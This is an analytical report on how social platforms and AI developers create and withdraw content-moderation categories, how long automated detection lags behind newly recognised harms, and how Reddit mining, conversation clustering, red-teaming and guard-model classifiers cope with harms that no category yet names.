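Governments can influence a company without passing a law. Zuckerberg wrote to Congress in August 2024 that senior officials in the Biden administration had "repeatedly pressured" Facebook in 2021 to remove posts about COVID-19. Under President Trump, the government has instead pressed platforms to remove less. *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform "Censorship"?* (Macpherson, 2025) describes a Federal Trade Commission request for evidence that platforms had "denied or degraded" people's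 access because of what they said.

Campaigners disagree about whose pressure mattered. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, blames right-wing pressure for the loosening of election rules before 2024. The Open Markets Institute (2025), which campaigns against monopolies, blames administrations of both parties, as well as advertisers and the companies' business models. Both groups have an interest in the answer. Their accounts are compatible if companies respond to whoever holds power.

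Ownership is another cause, and none of the seven explanations covers it well. HIIG, the institute behind the Platform Governance Archive, found that under Elon Musk, X's policies changed most on misinformation. Musk had strong opinions on moderation and didn't need advertisers or governments to persuade him to act on them.

### When regulators write the list

European regulators have begun to supply categories themselves. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts a post must send the user a statement of its reasons and submit a copy to a public database. Each statement must name one category from a fixed list. Other laws, not the list, determine what is illegal, and the list doesn't require platforms to ban anything.

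The EU's first list had 14 categories, and a revision that took effect in July 2025 raised the number to 17. The EU dropped the separate categories for pornography, non-consensual behaviour and "scope of platform service". It added consumer information, cyber violence, cyber violence against women, and three categories for content that fits nowhere else. Non-consensual intimate imagery now comes under cyber violence, and adult nudity under "other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

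The UK's Online Safety Act bases its categories on crimes instead. It lists more than 130 "priority offences", which Ofcom grouped into 17 kinds, including terrorism, fraud, intimate image abuse and animal cruelty. Platforms must assess the risk of each kind and take proportionate steps against it. The government can extend the list, and has since added cyberflashing (sending someone an unwanted sexual image) and encouraging serious self-harm. Platforms therefore take on a duty to act when the UK adds an offence, unlike when the EU adds a category, which only changes how they describe what they have already done.

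Platforms have often reported their moderation decisions under vague categories. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), the first audit of the large social networks' entries, found that the most common category at YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn, TikTok and Instagram was "scope of platform service", which means only that the company considered the content outside what its service is for. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion entries from eight platforms around the 2024 European elections and found that the early concerns about transparency still held about a year after the database opened. It also found no meaningful change in reported moderation around the elections, but the structure of the database may have hidden one.

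Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, think the list of categories is partly to blame for vague answers, which are usually attributed to saving work. They used GPT-4.1 to match 447 policy documents from 31 large services to the 17 current categories. The model assigned "other violation of provider's terms and conditions" most often, in 21.4% of cases, although neither saving work nor fear of a regulator could explain its choices.

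This result is weak evidence because the model was unreliable. When one of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, she agreed with only about 30% of the model's assignments, and with 12% for that residual category. Their better argument is that the list's categories overlap. Any post that breaks a platform's rule on violence also violates its terms, so both labels are true and the platform has no guidance on which to choose. The list also has no category for rules that aren't about harm, such as a marketplace's requirement that sellers verify their identity.

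The categories fit some services much better than others. Wikipedia's policies included only two of the 14 substantive categories, while the median service's included 12. Ranucci and colleagues suggest a second required field to record whether a rule concerns harm, commerce, procedure or eligibility.

By one estimate, over 99.8% of statements in the database rely on the platform's own terms and not on a law. This doesn't mean that 99.8% of entries are in a residual category, because the database records the category in a separate field, and a platform can cite its own terms and still choose "violence".

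Although Europe has a common list of category names, the categories themselves still differ, and the 2025 revision has not made the data comparable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found significant compliance problems at all eight platforms it examined, including differences consistent with the platforms interpreting their duties differently.

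### Triggers and longer-term causes

The two tables code the main additions and withdrawals of categories. A trigger is a specific event in the months before the change, and a longer-term cause is a pressure that would have existed without that event. Identifying the longer-term cause often takes judgement, and another coder could reasonably fill in some cells differently. The term "shock" includes outside events such as the pandemic, as it does in Ananny and Gillespie's work.

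| Addition | Immediate trigger | Probable longer-term cause |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, trademark infringement, 2009–10 | Litigation: La Russa's lawsuit | Commercial: more celebrities and brands |
| Tumblr, promoting self-harm, 2012 | Shock: article on "thinspiration" | Technology: searchable picture blogs |
| Twitter, targeted abuse, 2013 | Shock: threats against Criado-Perez | Commercial: stock-market listing |
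| Reddit and Twitter, NCII, 2015 | Shock: celebrities' stolen photographs | Law: campaigns to make NCII a crime |
| YouTube, hateful videos with advertisements, 2017 | Commercial: boycott | Commercial: reliance on advertising |
| Reddit and Twitter, sexual deepfakes, February 2018 | Shock: reports of face-swapped videos | Technology: easy face-swapping |
| Reddit, paid sexual services, March 2018 | Law: FOSTA | Political: campaign against trafficking |
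| Tumblr, adult content, December 2018 | Commercial: removal from the App Store | Commercial: advertising |
| Instagram, graphic self-harm, 2019 | Shock: Molly Russell's death becomes widely known | Political: threat of British regulation |
| Large platforms, COVID-19 falsehoods, 2020 | Shock: the pandemic | Political: pressure since the 2016 election |
| Facebook, stereotypes and Holocaust denial, 2020 | Commercial: boycott | Research: data on antisemitic violence |
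| YouTube, claims of a stolen election, 2020 | Shock: the disputed result | Political: pressure since the 2016 election |
| Pornhub, videos from unverified users, 2020 | Commercial: loss of card payments | Law: liability for abuse videos |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, CBRN thresholds, 2023 | Research: early tests and forecasts | Technology: more capable models |
| OpenAI, emotional reliance, 2025 | Litigation: the Raine family's lawsuit | Technology: lifelike conversation |
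| X, Grok's undressing of real people, January 2026 | Shock: mass creation of such images | Technology: image editing by chatbot |
| Anthropic, deceptive campaigns, November 2026 | Research: its own misuse investigations | Technology: chatbots that search the web |

| Withdrawal or narrowing | Immediate trigger | Probable longer-term cause |
|---|---|---|
| OnlyFans, planned ban on explicit content, 2021 | Shock: outcry from its performers | Commercial: reliance on that content |
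| Twitter, claims about the 2020 election, January 2022 | None visible | The election had passed |
| Twitter, COVID-19 falsehoods, November 2022 | New owner | Political: Musk's opinions |
| Tumblr, nudity, November 2022 | None visible | Commercial: users lost after 2018 |
| Twitter, misgendering, April 2023 | None visible | New owner |
| YouTube, claims about the 2020 election, June 2023 | None visible | Political: Republican investigations |
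| Meta, COVID-19 falsehoods, June 2023 | End of the emergency | Political: criticism of the rules |
| OpenAI, "military and warfare", January 2024 | None visible | Commercial: government customers |
| Meta, parts of its hate speech rule, January 2025 | Political: Trump's election | Research: evidence of wrongful removals |
| OpenAI, persuasion threshold, April 2025 | Research: new criteria for risks | Unclear |
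| Anthropic, political campaigning, September 2025 | Commercial: users' complaints | Unclear |

### Does scandal explain additions better than withdrawals?

Shocks triggered eight of the 17 additions but only one of the 11 withdrawals. Newspaper exposés also started two of the commercial cases, the YouTube boycott and Pornhub's loss of card payments. Five of the withdrawals have no visible trigger, which fits Ananny and Gillespie's remark about exceptions being quietly undone.

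A plausible reason for the difference is that a harmful post left online often has an identifiable victim whose story a newspaper can tell, while an overly broad rule affects many people slightly, and each may know only about their own deleted post.

But the comparison is confounded by time, because nine of the 11 withdrawals date from November 2022 or later, compared with four of the 17 additions. Only one of those 13 recent changes followed a shock, so shocks may have mattered less in recent years to both additions and withdrawals. Most of the recent additions also come from AI developers, which may behave differently from social media companies.

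The result also depends on what counts as a withdrawal. Scandals over wrongful removals have often produced exceptions, which the tables leave out. In June 2009, for instance, YouTube changed its rules on violence so that it could keep a video of a dying Iranian protester. If the tables counted each exception as a narrowing, scandal would explain many more of the narrowings. Scandal seems to explain small changes that widen or narrow categories, while whole categories more often disappear after a change of owner, government or circumstances.

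### Why famous cases mislead

Almost any rule change at a large platform will appear to follow a scandal. Stylianou and colleagues mention a *Wired* list of Facebook's 21 biggest scandals of 2018. If those scandals had occurred at random times during the year, a rule change on any given day would have had about an 83% chance of coming within a month after one. A scandal just before a rule change is therefore weak evidence that it caused the change, unless the new rule closely fits the incident, as Twitter's did in 2013.

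The tables also leave out shocks that did not change the categories. Ananny and Gillespie note that some outcries end with a quick apology. To measure how often scandals change the categories, a researcher would have to list the scandals first and then check whether a change followed each one.

Most rule-making attracts no attention. Between 2009 and 2010, Twitter added 353 words about spam and related abuse to its rules, covering practices such as selling usernames or rapidly following and unfollowing people. Motherboard remarks that nobody cared. In early 2016, spam still took up most of the rules page.

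Facebook's internal rulebook also changed unnoticed. Klonick compared two leaked versions, and the later one listed changes to the rules on animal insides, bodily fluids, edited photographs and how to tell a PKK flag from a Kurdish one. Jud Hoffman, who oversaw such rules, told her that his team saw something new every day and tried not to reverse itself every week. These changes came mainly from moderators encountering posts that the old wording didn't cover, and few would appear in a table of famous cases.

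## How long does detection lag behind a new harm?

A company can write a new rule quickly but may need years to find the posts that break it. Facebook banned hateful content in 2005, yet in late 2017 users were still the first to report about three-quarters of the hate speech it removed.

- *First public record:* a news story, study or court case describes the harm.
- *First named rule:* a company mentions the harm in its rules, or in the standards it sets for its own model.
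- *First automated detection at scale:* software finds a substantial amount of the harm without waiting for users to report it.
- *First published measure:* someone publishes a figure for how common the harm is, or for how much of it a company finds.

Each lag runs from the first public record:

rule lag = date of first named rule − date of first public record

detection lag = date of first automated detection at scale − date of first public record

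measurement lag = date of first published measure − date of first public record

If the detection lag is longer than the rule lag, the difference is the time during which a company has a rule but depends mainly on users to find violations. A lag can also be negative, as when AI developers set thresholds for help with biological weapons before anyone had made such a weapon with a chatbot.

### Six harms and their dates

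In the table, "at the latest" means the harm was on record by that date but may be older. "No firm date" means the date has not been established yet, though a record of it may exist.

| Harm | First public record | First named rule | First automated detection at scale | First published measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm imagery | 2010 at the latest (researchers' count of pro-eating-disorder blogs) | February 2012 (Tumblr's announcement) | Early 2019 at the latest (Instagram's figures) | October 2019 (Instagram's figures) |
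| Real NCII | August 2014 at the latest (celebrities' stolen photographs) | February 2015 (Reddit's announcement) | April 2017, for copies of reported images (Facebook) | No firm date |
| Deepfake NCII | Late 2017 (face-swapped videos on Reddit) | February 2018 (Reddit, Twitter and Pornhub) | No firm date for new images | No firm date |
| Hate speech | Before the platforms existed | 2005 (Facebook's terms of use) | Late 2017 (Facebook's figures) | May 2018 (Facebook's first enforcement report) |
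| Election interference through fake accounts | 2016 at the latest (Internet Research Agency) | October 2019 at the latest (separate section in Facebook's rules) | No firm date; Facebook has removed networks since 2017 | No firm date for a prevalence figure |
| Chatbot-related delusion | August 2025 at the latest (the Soelberg case) | October 2025 (OpenAI's safety tests) | October 2025, for estimates only (OpenAI) | October 2025 (OpenAI's estimate) |

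Companies named three of the harms, both kinds of NCII and chatbot-related delusion, within about six months of the dates in the second column. Detection usually took longer. Facebook began matching copies of real intimate images about two years and eight months after the celebrity photographs spread. Instagram was finding self-harm images at scale by early 2019, eight or nine years after the count of blogs.

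Existing tools for an older harm can sometimes detect some cases of a new one from the start. Facebook's hash matching could in principle block re-uploads of a known deepfake as easily as re-uploads of a real photograph, though it could not block a new deepfake.

A company may publish no separate figure for a harm because it counts that harm under a broader category. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) lists 14 policy areas for which the company published Facebook figures in late 2021, and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is not among them. Meta may have counted it under adult nudity, in which case nobody outside the company could separate it from the rest of that category.

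For election interference, the time it takes to detect one operation differs from the time it takes to recognize the whole category. Meta described an Iranian network that began targeting English speakers in the summer of 2025. The company disrupted it in the last quarter of that year, before it had built a real audience. The delay was months at most, for a harm that companies had been studying for nine years. Such delays can be calculated only for networks that a company eventually catches.

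### What Facebook has found since 2018

Facebook published its first enforcement figures in May 2018, a month after YouTube, as EFF noted at the time. They included the proactive rate, which is the share of the content Facebook acted on that it had found before users reported it. In *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time* (2018), Guy Rosen, then the company's vice-president of product management, gave a rate of 96% for nudity and 38% for hate speech, and admitted that for hate speech "our technology still doesn't work that well".

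Facebook added bullying in its second report, that November. The table compares bullying with terrorism and hate speech. A dash means the documents named in this section contain no figure for that quarter, though Facebook may have published one elsewhere.

| Quarter | Terrorism | Hate speech | Bullying and harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2017 | 97% | 24% | Not yet reported |
| January–March 2018 | 99.5% | 38% | Not yet reported |
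| July–September 2018 | – | 52% | 15% |
| April–June 2020 | – | 95% | – |
| July–September 2020 | – | – | 26% |
| October–December 2020 | – | – | 49% |
| October–December 2021 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 58.8% |

The early terrorism figures cover posts related to Al Qaeda and ISIS. They come from Sinister Security's *Facebook's first content moderation report finds terrorism posts up 73 percent* (2018), a blog's copy of a press report. The first bullying figure comes from Rosen's *How Are We Doing at Enforcing Our Community Standards?* (2018), where he also wrote that hate speech detection had risen "from 24% to 52%". The 24% is probably from late 2017, because his earlier post gave 38% for the following quarter. The mid-2020 figure comes from AdExchanger. The two later bullying figures for that year come from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (2021), and the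 last row comes from Meta.

Terrorism detection was therefore nearly complete by this measure when the public series began. Hate speech detection took about two and a half years to catch up. Bullying detection improved a great deal, but at the end of 2021 users were still the first to report about two-fifths of the bullying content Facebook acted on.

The ranking was different on Instagram, where the proactive rate in the same quarter was 82.1% for bullying and 79.5% for terrorism. The rate depends on how often users report a harm as well as on how well software finds it, so differences between services may partly reflect how their users behave. The figures of 97.7% for terrorism and 58.8% for bullying are not fixed properties of those harms.

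The figures are not fully comparable over time because the counting rules changed several times. In 2020 Facebook moved "cruel and insensitive" content out of hate speech and revised earlier figures. From the last quarter of 2022, Meta counted content as found proactively only if it had acted before anyone reported it, whereas previously its software only had to detect the content first. From the third quarter of 2023, it stopped treating every comment under a reported post as reported too, which raised the proactive rate for several categories without any improvement in the software.

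Meta then deliberately reversed some of the gains. In January 2025, it cut back automatic searches by turning off some systems that made too many mistakes and raising the confidence threshold for others to remove a post. Meta acknowledged that it then found a smaller share of content before users did across a range of policy areas. Social Media Today put the drop in the first quarter at 12% for bullying and 7% for hateful conduct, and later reported a 20% drop for bullying over three quarters. It is unclear whether these figures are percentages or percentage points.

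Meta kept searching for the most severe harms. In the first half of 2026 it acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content and found more than 97% of them itself, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026).

### Why are some harms easier to detect?

Harmful content is easiest to detect when people repeatedly share it in the same form, because hash matching can find the copies. In 2018 Facebook extended its matching system to old images of terrorist propaganda, and removals rose sharply, though Rosen attributed part of the rise to a bug fix. Matching also helped Facebook act on 15.4 million items of graphic violence in the third quarter of 2018, more than ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2017.

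Bullying posts are rarely copies of earlier ones, and the same words can be friendly or cruel. Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) discusses the greeting "hi slut", which can be harmful if several people post it on someone's page. A classifier that uses only the words can't determine whether the writer and the recipient are close friends. Facebook found 15% of bullying in 2018, and it did so while searching for other kinds of violation.

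A company can reduce this problem by writing a rule that ignores context. Meta bans derogatory sexual terms like that one regardless of intent. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (2021), Meta also removes content that may incite violence even when it is unclear whether the writer is joking, such as when one friend tells another "I'll kill you!" This approach removes more jokes, but it may be one reason Meta's proactive rate for violence and incitement was 96.6% in late 2021, far above its rate for bullying.

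Classifiers also need examples to learn from. Rosen wrote in 2018 that Facebook often lacked enough of them in less widely used languages and for problems that people seldom reported. Users don't report a new harm that the reporting menu doesn't list, so reviewers label few cases and the software has little to learn from. By 2018, platforms had collected a decade of moderation decisions about nudity and hate, while a company that names a new harm may start with almost none.

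Language models may shorten this step, because they can apply a written definition without thousands of past decisions to learn from. In 2025 Meta said language models were beginning to do better than people in some policy areas. In its figures for the first half of 2026, Meta credited them with closing gaps in its enforcement on adult nudity, whose prevalence on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. But nudity is one of the oldest and best-labelled categories, so this result is weak evidence of how soon a language model could find a harm that companies have only just noticed.

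Languages with few labelled examples fall further behind. Facebook improved its Burmese hate speech classifier only after a major controversy over posts that reportedly incited genocide against Muslims in Myanmar. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) reports that the change increased automatic removals by 39%. A date for "first automated detection" that is correct for English can therefore be years too early for Burmese.

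### How can a company find 97% and still miss most of it?

The proactive rate ignores violating posts that stay up, so it can rise even when a company removes fewer posts. Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts a month and software finds 400 of them.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Removed after software found them | 400 | 400 |
| Removed after users reported them | 100 | 12 |
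| Proactive rate | 80% | 97% |
| Share of all hateful posts removed | 5% | 4.1% |

The software performed equally well in both months. The company acted on fewer user reports in the second month, perhaps because it had fewer reviewers, so its proactive rate rose.

To find how much of a harm the company detects itself, one has to multiply two numbers:

share of all violating posts removed after software found them = proactive rate × share of all violating posts removed

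In May 2021 Facebook (2021) said that, of the hate speech it removed, it had found about 97% before anyone reported it. Leaked company documents suggested that it was removing only about 5% of hateful content that year, according to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). The two figures don't contradict each other, because only the second is a share of all hateful content. If both are right and use the same definition of hate, Facebook's software led to the removal of about 4.9% of hateful posts. That result is approximate because the company may have defined hate differently in the leaked estimate.

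Fake accounts are a clearer example, because both numbers come from Meta. Over three months in late 2021, Facebook took down 1.7 billion fake accounts and found 99.9% of them before users reported them. It still estimated that fake accounts made up 5% of its monthly active users. Ernst & Young, an accounting firm, checked how Meta had calculated these figures, but gave no opinion on whether Meta had labelled content correctly.

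According to Meta's *Bullying and Harassment*, the prevalence figure for bullying covers only cases that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context. It therefore leaves out many of the cases that software is most likely to miss.

Outside researchers have sometimes directly measured the share of violations that moderators leave up. Park and colleagues studied comments in 97 of Reddit's most popular communities, where volunteers do much of the moderation. They set their classifiers to catch nearly every violation of eight widely shared norms, such as those against bigotry and personal attacks, and then paid people to check a sample of the flagged comments. Moderators had removed about one in twenty violating comments in 2016–17 and about one in ten in December 2020. They were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove inflammatory political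 claims and misogynistic or vulgar insults.

### What happened to 540,000 tweets?

Tonneau and colleagues ran a larger study of the same kind on Twitter. They started with all 375 million public tweets from the 24 hours beginning on September 21, 2022. Another team had collected each tweet about ten minutes after it appeared. From these they drew samples totalling 540,000 tweets, covering eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. Three trained native speakers labelled each sampled tweet, using the definition of hateful conduct in Twitter's own policy. Five months later the researchers checked which tweets were still online.

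By then 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, though users may have deleted some of them themselves. Accounts that Twitter suspended had posted 8.6% of the hateful tweets, so Twitter probably removed between 8.6% and 20.4%.

The researchers compared each kind of tweet with neutral tweets, taking account of differences between the tweets and their authors.

| Kind of tweet | Added chance of removal, compared with neutral tweets |
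|---|---|
| Scams | 29 percentage points |
| Adult content | 17 percentage points |
| Hate speech | 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the statistical model |

The estimates for hate speech were so small that hateful tweets may have been removed largely for other reasons. Tweets with violent hate were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, and some that openly called for mass violence stayed up. More popular hateful tweets were, if anything, less likely to disappear. But only about 0.29% of all the tweets were hateful, which may have been too few to detect moderate differences among them.

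Elon Musk bought Twitter during the five months, which makes it harder to tell whose enforcement the study measured. The researchers attribute most of that enforcement to the old management. The old moderation team stayed for about a month and did not promptly remove even the most obvious violent hate. Excluding accounts that Musk reinstated also did not change the estimates. An earlier study of English tweets from 2020 found an even lower removal rate of 3.6% after one month.

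### Was the problem detection or the decision to enforce?

The gap in removal rates between scams and hate does not answer this question, because either of two causes could produce it. Scammers often post the same link many times, which may make their tweets easier to find, but Twitter may also have worked harder to find them.

Tonneau and colleagues therefore tested what software could have done. None of the systems they tried could safely delete hateful tweets by itself. A setting that caught most of the hate also caught many harmless tweets, especially rude ones that did not attack a protected group. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model released after the tweets were collected, had the same problem when it classified tweets without first being given examples. The systems did particularly badly in non-European languages.

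The software was much better at ranking tweets for human review. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. In a million tweets, about 2,900 would be hateful, and reviewers who read the top 32,000 would find roughly 1,450 of them. They would read about 22 tweets for each hateful one they found, compared with about 345 if they chose tweets at random.

The researchers then simulated a system in which reviewers worked down such a list, with popular tweets moved up. They used the number of moderators the company had reported for each language. On average, those moderators would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets, which the study used as a stand-in for how many people saw them. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, or roughly $66 million at its 2021 level. Across all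 eight languages, the cost would have been 7.9% of revenue.

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persisted on Twitter because of how the company used its resources, not because of technical limits. Their evidence supports this fairly well for English and German. Twitter could have employed more people to read the highest-scoring tweets. Explicit calls for mass violence also stayed online, which suggests that it was not prioritizing the worst cases.

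I would be wrong, however, to treat money and technology as separate constraints, because weak software is what makes so many reviewers necessary.

The worse the company's automated detection is, the more moderators it needs to enforce its rules, and it decides whether to pay for them. With a perfect classifier, it would need almost none. In Arabic, where detection was worse, it would have needed at least ten times as many moderators as in German to prevent a similar share of engagement with harmful content.

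The simulation also has weaknesses. The staffing figures come from a November 2023 company report, after Musk's layoffs, so they may understate how many moderators Twitter had in September 2022. The study assumes that reviewers act soon after a tweet appears, and it covers only text. It calls the cost feasible because it is less than the maximum fines under British and German law, but a company may expect to pay much less than the maximum, or nothing. German law already required platforms to remove illegal hate speech, and Twitter removed no more of it in German than in other languages.

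Meta's cutback in 2025 is more direct evidence that enforcement can be a choice, because the company turned off systems it already had. Benjamin Good, the Meta policy director who testified to the Australian inquiry into antisemitism, conceded that some content may stay up because nobody reports it, according to Information Age. The inquiry also heard that Meta had left up at least four antisemitic posts that users had reported, and removed them only after someone asked for a review.

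### Why most lag estimates are too short

The start date is usually the least certain of the four. Measuring from the Huffington Post article of February 2012 instead of the 2010 count of blogs shortens the detection lag for self-harm imagery from about nine years to seven. People were probably sharing such images before either date. A first public record can only come after the harm begins, so measuring from it understates how long victims waited.

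The length of the lag depends on how much hate speech software must find before detection counts as working. On Facebook, software found 24% of the hate speech the company removed in late 2017, more than half in the third quarter of 2018, and 95% in mid-2020. Those dates are about 12, 13 and 15 years after the 2005 rule. If detection counts as working only when it finds most of the hate speech that users post, the leaked estimate suggests that Facebook had still not achieved this in 2021.

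Leaving out harms that companies still can't detect also makes the typical lag look shorter. If platforms have no reliable way to find new deepfakes, the lag for deepfakes is already nine years and growing, yet an average of only finished lags would omit it. Statisticians can correct for this by recording an unfinished lag as "at least nine years", but six harms are too few for a useful average.

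This correction is impossible for harms that nobody has recognised, because they have no recorded start date and no row in the table. People may now be suffering from something they regard as a private misfortune, as many victims of intimate image abuse did before it had a name.

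## How do AI safeguards handle harms that no category names?

When no category names a harm, someone has to notice it before an AI developer can find or block it. Language models have made finding and blocking much faster, because some guard models can apply a rule as soon as a person has written it. They help less with noticing new harms, since nobody can write a rule about a harm they don't know exists.

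### Building a list of harms from Reddit posts

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) searched Reddit discussions of AI for new harms. The team, mostly from Google, used a cheap language model for most of the work.

1. The researchers labelled 124 posts from 90 communities by hand, and used them to write and test instructions for a filter that picks out posts about AI harms.
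2. They ran the filter on two months of posts from across Reddit, chose the 1,000 communities with the highest share of such posts, and refined the instructions on another 310 labelled posts.
3. They applied the filter to 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026, which left about 575,000.
4. The model labelled each remaining post for features such as who was affected, and summarised the harm in two or three sentences.
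5. It extracted short phrases from the summaries, such as "API token leaks", and merged similar ones in batches of 200 until about 43,000 were left.
6. It sorted the 20,000 most common phrases into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, then assigned the posts to them.

The computing cost $3,515, so a company could afford to repeat the exercise every month.

Much of what the filter found was minor. The model assigned 45% of the posts to user frustration, which includes many routine complaints about products. One of the more informative narrow subcategories contained about 8,500 posts expressing grief over losing an AI companion. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. OpenAI's category of emotional reliance covers attachment to a model, but not what happens to attached users when the company withdraws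 it.

To check the list, the researchers compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, an expert taxonomy with 24 entries. The Reddit list fully covered 13 of them, partly covered eight and missed three: the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. For one of the partly covered entries, the Reddit list left out weapons development. Reddit users posted about some of these subjects, but too rarely for the model to create a category. The Reddit list also had entries that the MIT repository lacked, including companion grief, unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms, and the extra work that falls on employees when managers adopt AI too early.

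This comparison shows that the method recovers many of the known harms that individuals experience directly. It can't show how many unknown harms the method missed, because nobody has a list of those. The Reddit list is also not fully independent of expert lists. The researchers didn't give the model an existing taxonomy to copy when it built the categories, but its training data probably included several.

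### What did the Reddit study miss?

The researchers report that 70% of the posts the filter flagged really described an AI harm (a precision of 0.70) and that it flagged 97% of all such posts (a recall of 0.97). They calculated both figures from a sample of 100 posts, half of which the filter had flagged. Of the 50 flagged posts, 35 described an AI harm, as did one of the 50 others, so the filter had flagged 35 of the 36 such posts in the sample.

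That recall is probably too high for the full dataset, where the filter flagged only a tenth of the posts. If one in 50 of the roughly 5.2 million unflagged posts also described an AI harm, the filter would have missed about 104,000 such posts. It found about 400,000, so its recall would be about 80%. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single missed post.

For new harms, the last step is a bigger problem than the filter. The model sorted only the 20,000 most common phrases, so a rare harm could drop out even if the filter caught every post about it. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. When two researchers checked the model's categories for 60 posts, they at first agreed on only 72% of the posts.

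Other gaps come from relying on Reddit posts. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and the researchers did not test the method systematically in other languages. For a harm to appear in the posts, someone also has to recognise it, connect it with AI and be willing to write about it in public. Someone whose chatbot keeps confirming a delusion may see nothing to complain about, and a woman who doesn't know that a fake nude of her exists can't report it.

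Rowe and colleagues argue that their method can reveal a harm within days, much faster than incident reports or revisions of expert lists. Posts about companion grief rose within days of OpenAI's changes, but the researchers built their final list from all 18 months of posts, after both peaks. The study therefore shows that the evidence was available in August 2025, but not that the method would have identified grief as a new category that month. They could test this by running the method only on posts from before September 2025.

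### Conversations, incident reports and red-teaming

A developer can also study its users' conversations, which outsiders can't see. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how Anthropic does this with a system called Clio. One language model extracts the main features of each conversation and leaves out personal details. The system groups similar conversations, another model summarises each group, and a third checks the summaries for private information. Clio can reveal a use that nobody thought to look for, even if the users see no harm in it.

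To protect privacy, however, Clio discards small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. If a harm occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, a million conversations will contain about ten cases, and Clio would discard a group that small. Five million would contain about 50, but the harm would appear in the results only if Clio put all of them in the same group. *Urania* (2025) proposes a similar system with formal privacy guarantees, which it says earlier systems lacked. The proposed system reports only keywords that several conversations share, so it would also tend to hide a harm that affects very few people.

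Incident databases are better suited to rare, severe harms, because a single case is enough for an entry. According to Rowe and colleagues, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) runs, relies on language models to collect incidents from the news and holds more than 17,000. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports and has more than 1,600. Both depend heavily on someone making the harm public, so they will tend to miss harms that are gradual, embarrassing or too ordinary to make the news.

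Red-teaming is the only one of these methods that can find a harm before it hurts anyone. But testers mostly look for problems they can imagine, and a test that lasts an afternoon can't reproduce a year of daily conversations with an AI companion. Rowe and colleagues likewise note that advance testing often misses harms that develop over long periods or in particular settings.

### Three kinds of guard model

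Once someone has described a new harm, the developer needs software that can recognise it. How quickly the developer can build that software depends on the kind of guard model it uses.

A traditional safeguard is a classifier that learns fixed categories from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier never receives the written policy, so the developer has to retrain it to change a rule.

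With a second kind of guard model, the developer supplies a written policy along with the content to check each time the model runs, and can change the rules by editing the text. OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes another, which comes with 28 categories that its operator can extend, narrow or replace.

*TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists 13 versions of guard models and marks only four as accepting categories that users define. None of the four is a version of Llama Guard or ShieldGemma. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), however, counts both among the models that can take a written policy. The two papers may use different standards, since a model can accept the text of a new category without applying it well.

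The third approach is to train a classifier on examples generated from written rules. Anthropic described its version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The company writes a "constitution" that defines categories of harmful and harmless content. A language model that has not been trained to refuse requests then writes questions that span the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals, and software alters the examples to make them more varied. Anthropic then trains the classifier on these examples.

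*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the same idea to a guard model that anyone can download. Astroware AI wrote 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories and generated about 1.26 million examples. For each harmful subcategory, it also generated harmless requests with the same topic and vocabulary, so that the classifier would have to learn the difference in intent. Without these requests, the classifier might flag every prompt that mentions a weapon.

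With generated examples, a company no longer has to wait for users to report enough real cases, which was one cause of past delays in detection. But the examples include only the forms of a harm that the rule's author thought of or the language model generated. The HaloGuard report also warns that generated prompts tend to be cleaner and more uniform than real ones, which can make a classifier look more accurate than it is.

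### How do guard models perform on unseen categories?

A classifier can sometimes catch a harm that was missing from its training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports a direct test of this. The researchers trained a small classifier to label prompts as safe or unsafe, then trained it again without any examples from four randomly chosen topics. They scored both versions with F1, a common measure that is high only if precision and recall are both high:

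F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Topic | F1, trained on all topics | F1, trained without this topic |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The classifier did about as well without examples of three of the topics, probably because requests for help with violence or fraud resemble other unsafe requests. The result for false information is less impressive because the researchers did not remove the dataset's separate topic for causing material harm through misinformation. Copyright was harder. A request for the full text of a novel looks much like any other request about a novel.

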